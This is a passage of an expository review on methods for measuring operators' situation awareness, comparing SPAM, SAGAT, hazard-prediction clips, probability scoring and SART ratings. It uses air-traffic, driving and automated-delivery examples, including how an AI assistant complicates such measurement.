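The regular calls may explain part of this result, because students who know that the phone is about to ring can get ready for it. Surprisingly, however, Durso and colleagues also found that controllers who took longer to pick up had detected more planted errors in an earlier scenario. The researchers suggested that these controllers were more reluctant to take their attention off the traffic. If so, a slow pick-up can reflect sensible priorities. The finding comes from 12 people and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure workload separately before using the time to pick up as a substitute for it.

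The second delay is hard to interpret because answering time correlates with workload. An operator may answer slowly because she has lost track of the vehicles, or because she is talking to someone about vehicle 1 while she looks for the answer. Endsley raises the same objection to SPAM, and in her 2021 review she found that SPAM scores correlated with workload.

Letting people postpone questions biases the results toward quiet periods. In a hypothetical example, an operator can answer 90% of questions correctly in quiet periods and 50% in busy ones. Ten questions arrive, five in each kind of period. If she had to answer each one immediately, her expected score would be 70%. If she postpones four of the five busy-period questions until things calm down, her expected score rises to 86%. Her awareness in busy periods has not improved, but only one of her ten answers now measures it.

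A time limit for accepting a question reduces the problem, provided the tester reports the questions that lapse, because leaving them out would discard most of the evidence about the busiest moments. It also helps to log what the operator was doing when the signal came and when she accepted, since a long delay followed by a fast answer may mean only that she waited until she had time to look.

### Sensitivity and interference

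In Endsley's review, SPAM showed the expected difference in awareness in 64% of studies, compared with 85.5% for SAGAT. These percentages come from different sets of studies, so some of the gap may reflect what the researchers were comparing. Direct comparisons are more informative, and Salmon and colleagues describe two from 2000. In one, air traffic controllers used a traditional and an enhanced display. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness between the displays, but real-time probes did not. In the other, air defence teams worked through an easy and a demanding scenario. Both methods detected the difference, and their scores correlated. Endsley co-wrote both studies, and the results are consistent with her review's finding that real-time probes can work but miss more differences than SAGAT.

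*Measuring Situation Awareness*, the review of 14 systematic reviews, found no reported evidence on the reliability of real-time probes. A tester who plans to compare individuals would do well to check the reliability of their own questions.

SPAM avoids stopping the simulation, but it gives the operator a second task. Endsley found harm to performance or workload in six of the 15 studies that looked for it. In the first scenario of the 2026 experiment, the students who received no calls left the fewest conflicts between aircraft unresolved. Those who were asked about the future took longest to answer and left the most conflicts unresolved. Harder questions seem to take more attention away from the work, which is a problem for a measure meant to cover all three levels of situation awareness.

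Experience may affect how much the questions interfere with the work. The 2026 paper cites other studies that took account of expertise or the level of automation and found no interference with air traffic control. In construction, a study described in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. The two findings need not conflict, because people use "intrusive" in different senses. A SAGAT freeze stops the work while the operator answers, whereas a SPAM question competes with work that is still going on.

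### Three measures on the same people

An air-traffic experiment from 2008 compared SPAM, SAGAT-style questions and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating scale. Each of the 21 participants used all three, on different days. None had worked as a controller, but all had practised on the simulator beforehand. For SPAM, a voice in their headphones said "Ready" six times in a 20-minute run, and they pressed the space bar to hear each question. Participants answered all 15 SAGAT-style questions together, only at the end of the run. The researchers tested whether an awareness score improved the prediction of performance after accounting for each person's self-rated workload.

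The table shows how much of the variation in performance (r²) was associated with each score. A dash means the association did not meet the researchers' lenient threshold of p < .10.

| Outcome | SART | SAGAT-style questions | SPAM, time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace violations | .24 | .12* | .37 |
| Procedural errors | .20 | .19* | – |
| Collisions | – | – | .19 |
| Aircraft that left correctly | – | – | .26 |
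| Delays to aircraft | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a result that is not significant at the usual 5% level. The SART figure for violations comes from one SART subscale, and the figure for procedural errors comes from the combined SART score.

SPAM was the best predictor of collisions and airspace violations, but its advantage for violations was statistically significant only after the researchers included the interaction between answering time and workload. Among people who reported low or moderate workload, those who answered more slowly had more violations. People who reported high workload had few violations regardless of how long they took to answer.

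The number of tests makes the smaller coefficients hard to trust. Seven performance measures and six awareness scores (four from SART and one from each of the others) give 42 possible relationships. At a threshold of 10%, about four would look significant by chance if none were real. Participants answered only 3.4 of the six SPAM questions correctly on average, so a typical person's time score was based on three or four answers.

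SAGAT was also at a disadvantage because its 15 questions came after the last minute of a run, which made them a poor measure of awareness during the other 19 minutes. Participants answered only 35% of the questions correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SPAM predicts performance better than a properly run SAGAT.

The study is better evidence that SPAM interferes with the work of inexperienced people. In the SPAM runs, the total time aircraft waited at the edge of the sector for a participant to accept them was about 40% longer than in the runs with the other two measures. Participants also issued fewer commands and guided fewer aircraft out of the sector correctly.

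### Questions disguised as ordinary work

A tester can make a real-time probe less artificial by having one of the operator's colleagues ask it. At the delivery desk, a dispatcher might radio, "Are all four vans clear to finish their routes?" The tester supplies the wording and checks the reply against the vehicles' logs. If dispatchers ask this every day, the operator has no reason to treat it as a test or to suspect that anything is wrong. Durso and colleagues made their probes partly realistic by using the controllers' own telephone line, but they told the controllers in advance that some calls would be questions about the situation.

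Disguising test questions as routine calls limits what the tester can ask. A dispatcher has good reason to ask whether a van will arrive on time, but not how fast each of the four vans is going. A few plausible calls per shift cannot cover a job that requires knowing dozens of facts, and more calls would reveal the test or add to the workload. The operator may also resent learning that her colleagues were testing her. Telling staff that some calls in the coming months will be tests, without saying which, reduces the deception while keeping the tests hard to recognise.

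Embedded questions are especially useful in live operations, where the tester cannot freeze the traffic. Researchers have used probes in real settings as well as in simulators, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. In a real setting, however, the tester does not control the events that the questions are about. If the logs do not record when workers put out the cones, for example, the tester cannot tell whether the operator's answer about the closed lane was correct at the time.

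Safety also limits when testers can ask live questions. A tester who sees vehicle 3 heading for the barrier has to warn the operator at once and cannot question her first. Most live questions will therefore be asked during uneventful periods, and high scores then are poor evidence of what she would know in the seconds before a collision.

### When the operator can ask an AI assistant

SPAM accepts an answer that the operator looked up, on the assumption that someone who finds it quickly is familiar with the situation. An AI assistant weakens that assumption. Suppose the delivery desk gets an assistant that answers questions from the vehicles' data. The operator repeats the tester's question to the assistant and reads out the reply, "Vehicle 3", four seconds after the tester asked. The colleague who searched the map took just as long, but he had to understand what he saw there. She may not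 know where the vehicle is or why it is in trouble.

Simpler tools already raise the same difficulty. The simulator in the 2026 experiment could display an aircraft's predicted trajectory, so a student could answer some questions about the future by calling up the prediction. Students answered these questions slowly, which the paper attributes to extra calculation and checking. An assistant that did the checking would shorten the delay but might not improve the student's own projection.

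The assistant may also be wrong when its answer matters most. An assistant that relies on the same software as vehicle 3 could reply that every path is clear, and the operator might repeat this within two seconds. Since SPAM times only correct answers, the average delay would exclude her quick mistake. Testers therefore have to report accuracy alongside the times, even when most answers are correct.

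Some researchers regard awareness as a property of people and their tools working together, a view that *Measuring Situation Awareness* calls distributed. They would count the operator and assistant together as aware of the roadworks if the operator can get the answer in time, wherever it comes from. That standard is reasonable for routine work, but it suits a supervisor less well when her job is to catch the errors of the software that supplies the answers.

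EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has already adapted an existing query technique for controllers who work with automation, and paired it with a questionnaire about elements of awareness that controllers had identified. When the operator works with a conversational assistant, the people designing the measure must also decide whether the score should describe the operator alone or the operator and assistant together.

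To measure what an operator knows with and without an AI assistant, a tester can ask comparable questions with the assistant on and with it off. If she answers 90% correctly with it and 55% without it, most of the difference probably comes from the assistant. The result also depends on whether she knew it would be off, since with notice she would watch the map more closely than usual. When the assistant stays on, a log of her requests shows which answers she got from it, and a follow-up question such as "What makes you think so?" can show whether she understood them. She has to answer the follow-up without the assistant, or it will explain the answer for her.

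## Tests of what the operator expects to happen next

Tests of anticipation ask operators what they expect before an event, then compare their answers with what happens. An operator may fail to anticipate events even if they can find any fact on the screen within two seconds.

An operator's expectations about the surroundings and about the automated system come from different experience. An operator who has driven for years has watched thousands of pedestrians, but she may have seen the delivery vehicles she supervises encounter roadworks only twice, and a software update can make even that experience misleading. Most of the well-tested instruments measure only expectations about the surroundings.

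### When several futures are plausible

The projection queries in SAGAT and SPAM are about what will happen in the next seconds or minutes. A simulator can compute the answer if it follows from speeds and distances, as it does for vehicle 3 and the barrier, but not if it depends on what somebody decides to do. For example, a worker holding a cone beside the barrier may step into the lane in some runs and wait in others. An operator who predicts that he will step out is right in some runs and wrong in others, although she understands the situation equally well in both.

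If the operator expects a collision and prevents it, her forecast was good even though the collision never happened. Projection queries therefore need a condition such as "if nobody intervenes". On a real street, the tester can't replay the scene without her intervention and has to estimate what would have happened.

Some researchers score agreement between people instead of accuracy. *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context* (Al-Moteri, Alfuraydi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight studies of emergency teams and found no standard way to calculate a team's score. In one study, the researchers asked only projection questions because they assumed that projection matters most when a situation changes quickly. They scored how far team members' answers agreed, and teams with more agreement performed better clinically. Agreement may help a team coordinate, but it is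 a poor substitute for ground truth, because four operators could all wrongly expect vehicle 3 to steer round the cones.

### Traffic clips that stop before the hazard

Driving researchers avoid much of this difficulty by starting from filmed events. In a hazard prediction test, which is adapted from SAGAT, people watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat until the screen goes black just before a hazard develops. They then say what happens next. Earlier studies found a difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers when the screen went black, but not when the last picture stayed visible, because a frozen picture gives everyone time to study the clues.

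*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) reports three experiments that tested the method with British students. They earned up to two points each for naming the source of the hazard, its location and what would happen next. In the first experiment, 30 drivers watched 30 clips with a hazard and 10 without. Experienced drivers earned 77.8% of the points and novices 54.1%. That gap is large for groups that had driven for an average of only 3.7 and 2.1 years. It was less than half as large in the second experiment, so the first result is a poor guide to what other testers should expect.

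The second experiment, with 42 drivers, varied when the screen went black. Average scores were 88% when the clip ran until just before the hazard, 79% when it stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier and 57% when it stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier. Experienced drivers kept a similar lead at all three points. Moving the cut by about a second can therefore make the test much easier or harder.

In the third experiment, 30 drivers watched clips containing two kinds of hazard. Some hazards were visible beforehand, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. Others were hidden and had to be predicted from the surroundings, such as a person who might step out from behind a parked bus. Experienced drivers predicted both kinds about equally well. Novices did much worse than experienced drivers on the hidden hazards, but the difference between the groups on the visible ones was marginal. Hidden hazards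 may be closer to what a supervisor of automation has to predict. Before vehicle 3 plans its path, its movement shows no sign of the error, and the clue is the old markings that the workers have left on the road.

### Prediction compared with a timed button press

The established alternative is the hazard perception test, which Britain added to its licensing procedure in 2002. Learners watch a whole clip and press a button when they see a hazard developing. A press within a set time window earns one to five points, more for an earlier press. The computer records when learners press but not what they have seen, so a learner who presses because of a harmless cyclist can earn full marks for a pedestrian she never noticed.

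*A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* (Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues, 2019) used the same traffic scenes for both tests. The researchers filmed in China, Spain and the United Kingdom and recruited more than 300 drivers there, with different people taking each test. The timed test showed no difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers in speed or in the share of hazards they responded to, but it did show differences between nationalities. Chinese drivers responded later and less often, which the researchers attribute to a higher threshold for calling an event a hazard, since drivers in China meet so many hazards.

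The prediction test did separate experienced from inexperienced drivers. Among the 152 drivers analysed, experienced drivers predicted 50% of the hazards and inexperienced drivers 41%. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.48 times as high for experienced drivers (95% interval 1.10 to 1.99). This difference between the groups is useful, but many inexperienced drivers will still score higher than many experienced ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly by nationality, although drivers generally did better on clips from their own country.

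Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, tested hazard prediction and reaction time in 54 novice and 47 experienced drivers. Experience was associated with 45% of the variation in prediction scores but only 8% of the variation in reaction times. However, the experienced drivers were almost ten years older on average. When the researchers controlled for age, sex and education, the share for prediction fell to 9%, so much of the difference in prediction scores between the two groups cannot be separated from age.

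| Study | Drivers | Experienced | Novices or inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundall, experiment 1 | 30 | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Crundall, experiment 2 | 42 | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| Crundall, experiment 3 | 30 | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| Ventsislavova and colleagues | 152 | 50% | 41% |

The last row gives the share of hazards that drivers predicted correctly, and the others give the share of available points.

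Prediction tests can also be reliable. Wu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .862 for their final 20 clips. However, they used the same 101 people to choose the clips, partly to increase reliability, and to calculate alpha, so alpha would probably be lower in a new group.

The choice of clips has a large effect on scores. In the study across three countries, differences between clips accounted for 72% of the combined variation due to clips and people, and differences between people accounted for 28%. Two operators' scores are therefore comparable only if they saw the same clips or clips of known, equal difficulty. The researchers add that an analysis that ignores differences between clips makes results look more certain than they are. Crundall's three experiments used that kind of analysis.

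Timed tests have succeeded elsewhere. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, a brain-imaging study, novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to respond to hazards, while experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds. In some newer versions, people also click on the road user they are worried about, which shows what they noticed. Scores on one such test predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving, according to *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*.

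Timed tests also have better evidence from real roads. Ventsislavova and colleagues cite a few studies in which scores predicted later collisions, and an evaluation that linked the British test to a 17.4% fall in one class of collision. Wu and colleagues offer weaker evidence for prediction tests. The 23 drivers who reported a traffic violation in the past year averaged 3.66 points out of 6, and the 78 who reported none averaged 4.10. The paper gives p = .003, but the F value it reports corresponds to a p value of about .03. A test that is better at separating novices from experienced drivers may still be no better at identifying who will crash.

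### Predicting where an AI system will fail

None of these driving tests measures how well people predict what an automated system will do. A test of that can use the same method. People see a case and say whether the system will handle it, and the tester then runs the system on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 paper, describes Carlini's finding that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting the performance of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It also describes other researchers' finding that people's predictions become less reliable as systems become more capable. Carlini's result may not hold for experienced users of a current model, because GPT-4 is now old and people have had time to learn how such systems fail.

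One likely reason for poor predictions is that people generalise between cases that seem similar to them but differ for the machine. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how seeing a model's performance on one question changes people's beliefs about how it will do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. An operator at the delivery desk who has watched a vehicle cross a crowded market may stop worrying about roadworks, even though the market has good lane markings and the roadworks have misleading ones.

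Knowledge of a field doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers judged which of two ideas in their own area of AI research would work better. The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. A system built on a language model was right for 64.4%. These percentages are imprecise because the sample was small, and choosing between research ideas is a different task from predicting a single failure. But the result is a reason to test experts' forecasting skill instead of assuming they have it.

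Experts' ratings of how hard a case is may predict a model's accuracy better than the model's own confidence does. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on experiments that human experts had rated as easier or more feasible to predict, but their own confidence did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate, before they started, the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the experiment covered only models that answered without extended reasoning. An operator who adopts the system's stated confidence is likely to make the same error.

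At the delivery desk, a tester could play a clip of the roadworks from vehicle 3's camera, stop it, and ask the operator which way the vehicle will go. What the question measures depends on when the clip stops. At 8 seconds, the planned path is already on the map and the operator can read off the answer. At 3 seconds, she has seen the cones but the path has not appeared, so she needs to know that the vehicle relies on painted lines. The tester has to repeat the runs after each software update because the correct answer may have changed.

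As with SACRI in the control room, the tester has to score hits and false alarms, because percentage correct is misleading. If the vehicles cope with 95% of scenes, an operator who always predicts success is right 95% of the time. The tester can include more failures than occur in real work so that there are more to score, but an operator who learns from the test that half of all roadworks end in a crash would then expect too many crashes in real work.

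### Scoring a forecast given as a probability

Asking for a probability lets the operator express doubt, and gives the tester a way to handle several plausible futures. The most common score is the Brier score,

B = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the tester asks at 3 seconds how likely vehicle 3 is to enter the closed lane if nobody intervenes. One operator says 0.8 and another says 0.5. The vehicle enters the lane, so the first forecast costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second costs (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If the vehicle had steered round the cones, the first would have cost 0.64 and the second still 0.25.

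The score rewards honesty. If the true probability of the event is p, the average cost of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so an operator gains nothing by overstating or understating their confidence.

A single forecast is very weak evidence of how well someone forecasts. Suppose that vehicles of this type enter the closed lane at 60% of roadworks like these. An operator who gives the correct probability, 0.6, has an average squared error of 0.24, while a colleague who is too sure and says 0.8 has an average of 0.28. But when a vehicle does enter the lane, the operator's squared error is 0.16 and the colleague's is only 0.04, so the worse forecaster scores better on 60% of individual forecasts.

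Adding forecasts improves the comparison slowly. After ten separate roadworks, the colleague still has a 17% chance of being ahead and a 21% chance of a tie. The expected gap between their averages reaches twice its standard error after about 96 forecasts. Ten forecasts about the same roadworks, like answers from a single freeze, provide less information than ten about separate roadworks.

A low Brier score can also come from an easy set of cases. If vehicles fail in 5% of scenes, someone who knows only that figure and always answers 0.05 will have a Brier score of 0.0475. An operator who scores 0.038 has a score 20% lower, and that percentage reduction is a better measure of her skill than the raw score.

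Researchers can also use the probabilities to check calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If an operator is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they give a probability of 0.8 will occur. Calibration is not enough by itself, since a person who always says 0.05 is perfectly calibrated if the event occurs 5% of the time, but cannot tell a dangerous scene from a safe one.

Confidence ratings are harder to check. In Crundall's second experiment, drivers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and novices were about as confident as experienced drivers despite being less accurate. Crundall suggests that all the drivers were overconfident, the novices most of all. The comparison between the groups is sound, but the claim about all drivers depends on how one converts the ratings to percentages. A rating of 4 is 80% if the scale starts at zero, but 75% if a rating of 1 means no confidence.

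### Open-ended tests of anticipatory thinking

The tests described so far cover the next few seconds, and their questions have correct answers. An operator preparing for a summer of roadworks needs to anticipate more widely, by thinking of things that could go wrong before anyone asks about them. Geden, Smith and colleagues built a test of this with intelligence analysts in mind (*Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment*, 2019).

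People get ten minutes to list possible developments and the impact of each. One of the two topics was the effect of smart-home technology on older adults in ten years. Three trained raters score the answers from 1 to 5 for uniqueness, detail and how creatively each impact follows from its development. A fourth score counts the number of categories the answers cover. Only a person's best two answers count towards the three ratings, so listing many ordinary possibilities doesn't lower them.

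Geden and colleagues tested 210 online workers. Scores correlated at 0.53 with divergent thinking, the ability to produce many original ideas, and at 0.39 with a short reasoning test. They had almost no relation to mindfulness (0.05) or discomfort with ambiguity (−0.03), although the researchers had expected both to matter. The correlation with enjoyment of mental effort (0.12) was not significant either.

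The scoring partly explains the link with divergent thinking. In both tests, people list ideas and raters reward the unusual ones, so people who are good at thinking of unusual ideas score higher on both. The instructions call for "creative and unique responses". The score doesn't depend on whether a development is likely or actually happens. An operator who writes that workers may leave old lane markings on the road has named the failure that matters, but she would get few points for uniqueness if her colleagues wrote the same.

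Geden and colleagues did not compare the scores with job performance, and they list this as future work. In a more useful version for a delivery desk, operators would list the ways the vehicles could fail in the coming month, and testers would later check how many of the actual failures each operator had listed. The testers would also have to count the items on each list, because an operator who names 200 possible failures will include most of the real ones.

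### Behaviour that shows preparation

People also show what they expect by preparing for it. Fukui, Remtema and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Traffic Scenarios to Evaluate Driver Readiness in Automated Driving*, propose watching whether a driver's foot hovers over the brake or the throttle. They recorded drivers on a set route in ordinary traffic and identified several kinds of scene in which this happens. These suggest where testers could look for hovering, but the study does not establish that drivers who hover take over more successfully.

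A remote operator has no pedal, but she can prepare by opening vehicle 3's camera picture or moving the pointer to its stop command. On the slow console, where releasing a vehicle takes 3 seconds, she might start releasing vehicle 1 at 5 seconds because she expects trouble at the cones, which would free her to stop vehicle 3 from 8 seconds. Such preparation both reveals and improves her readiness to intervene. But some people hover over the stop command out of habit or nerves, so the tester has to compare each person's behaviour near the roadworks with their behaviour on quiet streets.

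The timing of a glance is a more ambiguous measure, because a late glance is weak evidence that somebody failed to anticipate a hazard. Crundall describes a simulator study in which learners were slower and less likely than experienced drivers to look at the clues to a coming hazard. But when the hazard was hidden, even driving instructors looked late at the clue, such as a parked van with a pedestrian behind it. They may have been watching the van with their peripheral vision, and a pedestrian behind a van becomes dangerous only when the car is close.

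Training can weaken the measure further. Crundall mentions two programmes that taught drivers to look at places where a hazard might be hidden. The researchers showed that the drivers then looked there, but not that they responded better to hazards. An early glance may then show only that the driver remembers the training.

### Choosing the right answer in hindsight

The people who prepare a hazard clip know how it ends, so the right answer can look more obvious to them than it was. Wu and colleagues began with 300 clips. Two experts removed those in which the source of danger was vague or there was more than one, which left 42. Two other experts chose where to stop each clip, and seven clips were dropped because these experts did not agree closely enough. Statistical checks then reduced the set to 20. Selection like this makes scoring fair, but it removes situations in which reasonable people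 expect different things.

The clips in *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills*, a test for e-scooter riders, likewise contain only hazards that actually developed. Riders choose from four answers, which takes less work to mark than free text. The wrong answers must be plausible for the test to work well, but a plausible wrong answer may also be a good forecast. For example, a rider who expects a van to pull out loses the point if the van stayed where it was, even if it might well have moved.

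Testers can reduce the problem by showing the shortened clip to experts who do not know the ending and asking each for a probability for every option. If the experts divide evenly between two outcomes, a question with one right answer does not suit that clip. Testers can drop the clip, or keep it and score operators' probability forecasts over many such clips.

### Clips that announce a hazard

Someone taking a hazard test knows that something is about to happen. Crundall's first question, "What was the source of the hazard?", presupposes a hazard. The clips without a hazard were included to discourage guessing, but the accuracy scores came only from the clips that had one, so a viewer who reported a hazard every time would not be penalized for false alarms.

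*An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences in the ability to identify hazardous situations*, by Ventsislavova, Rosenbloom and colleagues, describes a test that first asks whether there is a hazard and only then what happens next. If the tester scores both answers, people can no longer do well by always suspecting a hazard. They still watch with far more attention than an ordinary shift requires. Even in Crundall's first experiment, novices did worse on clips averaging 44 seconds than on clips averaging 24. A supervisor may wait hours for vehicle 3 to make a mistake, and studies of short clips can't show whether she would still be looking for it.

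### Correct predictions that do not lead to action

People can foresee a hazard and still choose not to respond to it. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* (Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers with and without a record of traffic offences. The offenders were as aware as the others of what the hazards were, where they were and what would happen next, so both groups would have passed a prediction test. But when asked what they would do, fewer offenders chose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking gradually.

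In *Risky Decision-Making and Hazard Prediction are Negatively Related*, Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues conclude that testers could assess prediction and risky decisions separately. People who predict hazards better tend to make fewer risky decisions, but one score cannot replace the other. Crundall also warns against judging drivers by prediction alone.

Critics of the timed test object that a button press depends on how dangerous an event has to seem before a person responds. The prediction test removes that threshold, which makes it a better measure of anticipation. But operators also have a threshold when they are working, and this complicates the case against the timed test. If an operator expects vehicle 3 to enter the closed lane but waits to see whether it will correct itself, she may miss the last moment to send the stop command.

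A tester can follow each prediction with a second question, "What would you do now?", and score the two answers separately. The second answer shows whether the operator knows what the situation requires. It is weaker evidence of what she would do on a busy shift, when stopping a vehicle delays a delivery and a false alarm has consequences.

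## Ratings by operators and by observers

An operator's confidence in what she expects affects whether she acts on it, and self-ratings record that kind of judgement. Testers can use both self-ratings and observers' ratings without a ground truth, for example on a real street where nobody logged every cone and barrier. But neither method includes a check that would reveal a mistaken score.

### The ten items of SART

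Taylor developed SART, the self-rating scale from the 2008 air-traffic experiment, for designing aircrew systems, and it has become the most common self-rating of awareness. After a run, the operator rates ten items, usually from 1 to 7. Three items concern the demand that the situation makes on attention, four concern the supply of attention the operator can give it, and three concern understanding. The score is

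SART = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

The ratings below are invented. They come from an operator who first drives a delivery vehicle by remote control and then supervises it while software drives.

| Group | Items | Driving | Supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | How unstable, complex and variable the situation is | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Supply | How alert the operator is, how hard she concentrates, how she divides her attention, how much capacity she has to spare | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
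| Understanding | How much information she has, how good it is, how familiar the situation is | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| **SART score** | | 12 − (15 − 16) = **13** | 12 − (6 − 16) = **22** |

Scores range from −14 to 46, so a rise of 9 points is substantial. The score rose only because the software made the operator's job feel calmer, and she understands no more than before. A supervisor who is out of the loop could score even higher, because she is likely to report low demand and plenty of spare capacity.

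The score includes attention because an operator whose attention is overstretched will probably miss the next change, however well she understands the present one. But the formula lets one point of lower Demand make up for one point of lost Understanding, and it is hard to see why the two should count equally. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites measurement research that treats the three groups as separate scales, which casts doubt on combining them into one score. Testers who use SART can avoid the problem by reporting the three scores separately.

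The Understanding score has its own weakness, because it can be high even when the operator has missed something. Operators rate how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. An operator who overlooked the roadworks still had a clear picture of a street she knows well, and could honestly rate all three items 7.

### The overlap with workload

In 2021, Braarud examined ratings from licensed control-room operators who had filled in both SART and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire. He used factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together. As Wang and colleagues report, SART's Demand and Supply fell into the same group as the workload items on mental demand, time pressure and effort, while Understanding formed a separate group. Seven of SART's ten items belong to Demand and Supply, so most of the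 form overlaps with a workload questionnaire. A 1991 flight-simulator study that Taylor co-wrote had similar results.

A measure of awareness can be sound and still correlate with workload, since a heavy workload can make people lose track of things. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. SART scores would probably reflect a fall like that, but they would also fall for an operator who was working harder and still following everything.

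### How ratings compare with probes

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, compared self-ratings with the two main kinds of probe, SAGAT and SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies in the meta-analysis found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, though a few found moderate correlations. Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. She cites studies in which SART scores rose with NASA-TLX workload scores and in which self-rated awareness rose with confidence.

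Endsley invented SAGAT, so she is not a neutral judge of which measure is wrong. The probes are still more credible, because testers can check the answers against a record.

Counting significant results may also make the link look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between SART and probe scores were 0.3, about three out of four studies with 20 people would not find it significant and would report no relationship. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise another of Endsley's reviews, on probes and performance, for using significance to score and select results. The practice makes effects look too large in that review, but in the comparison of ratings with probes, counting significant results could hide a modest correlation. Even so, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the two measures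 share only 9% of their variation, far too little for one to replace the other.

Ratings also depend on how things turned out. People who did well may rate their awareness favourably even if it was poor, and people who did badly may underrate it. Suppose two operators overlook the cones. In one run, a worker happens to move the barrier, and vehicle 3 drives through unharmed. In the other, it crashes. The operators knew equally little, but only the one whose vehicle crashed has a reason to lower her rating.

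Testers can reduce this effect by ending some runs before the outcome is clear and collecting the ratings then. This is harder in real work, where operators know when a crash has happened. Ratings collected at the end of a long shift also depend on memory. Green and colleagues warn that tired operators may remember a mission poorly and lose patience with the forms, and they advise testers to limit the number of surveys. A single form also gives only one score for hours of work, so an operator who followed everything except for 12 seconds at the roadworks would have little reason to give herself a low mark.

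### Higher ratings with the screens off

Wang and colleagues, at Cranfield University, used SART in an experiment on supervising automated vehicles. Their 18 participants, all postgraduate students or research staff, monitored an automated car in some runs and a drone in others. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a sound signalled danger, and up to three other vehicles or drones closed in from different directions. In some runs, participants watched four camera views. In others, the screens were off and participants wore a vest that vibrated at a spot matching the direction of each threat. In the remaining runs, they had both the camera views and the vest.

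Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. On Wang and colleagues' version of SART, which uses ratings from 1 to 10, the average for the car was 23.7 with only the vest and 21.3 with only the screens. For the drone, it was 21.5 with the vest and 16.0 with the screens. The published averages make it possible to work out where the extra points came from:

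| Source of the gain, vest alone compared with screens alone | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Understanding | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Higher Supply | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lower Demand | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| **Total gain in SART** | **2.4** | **5.5** |

The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding. More than half of each gain came from lower Demand, so people who could see nothing scored higher largely because the situation seemed less complicated to them. This breakdown only describes the averages. The effect of the display on Demand was not significant (p = .072), nor was the difference in Understanding between the vest alone and the screens alone (p = .092).

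Participants may really have known more with the vest. A vibration on the left shoulder blade is a simpler cue than a vehicle in one of four camera images, and everyone had practised before the experiment until they could identify single vibrations. Or they may have known less without realising it, because their screens were dark and they could not see what they were missing.

The experiment collected the data needed to decide between these explanations. After each run, participants reported the number, origin and order of the hazards. The simulator's program had set all three, so their answers could be checked, but the paper gives no figures for how many were correct. Its conclusion that vibration alone is sufficient for hazard awareness therefore rests on how aware participants felt. The vest also had an advantage it would lack on a real street, because the same program launched the hazards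 and sent the vibrations. A real vest would depend on sensors, and if they missed a hazard, a wearer without screens would have no other way to notice it.

The total also behaves oddly when the car and the drone are compared. With screens alone, participants reported less Understanding for the drone, which lowered the total by 2.1 points. They also reported more Supply, presumably because the harder task made them concentrate, and this more than offset the loss by adding 2.4 points. The drone's total was lower only because Demand was much higher.

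### Scales built on the three levels

Operators use the Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS) to rate how well they could identify the important elements of the situation, understand them and predict what those elements would do, and how well they knew what to do to reach their goals. In a second set of questions, they rate how much mental effort each of these took. Matthews and Beal adapted the approach for infantry missions as the Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS).

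Rating awareness and effort separately is a clear improvement on SART. If software takes over the driving, an operator can report that the vehicle became easier to follow without appearing to understand it better. But she still has to judge her own understanding. If she expects vehicle 3 to steer round the cones, she will rate her prediction highly even if it is wrong.

The evidence for these scales is thin and mixed. Endsley's meta-analysis found inconsistent agreement between probes and either CARS or MARS. The Low-Event Task Subjective Situation Awareness scale, which is for long, uneventful tasks, did however correlate with SAGAT in a train-driving simulator. This is encouraging for testing supervisors, whose work is also long and uneventful, but it is a single study.

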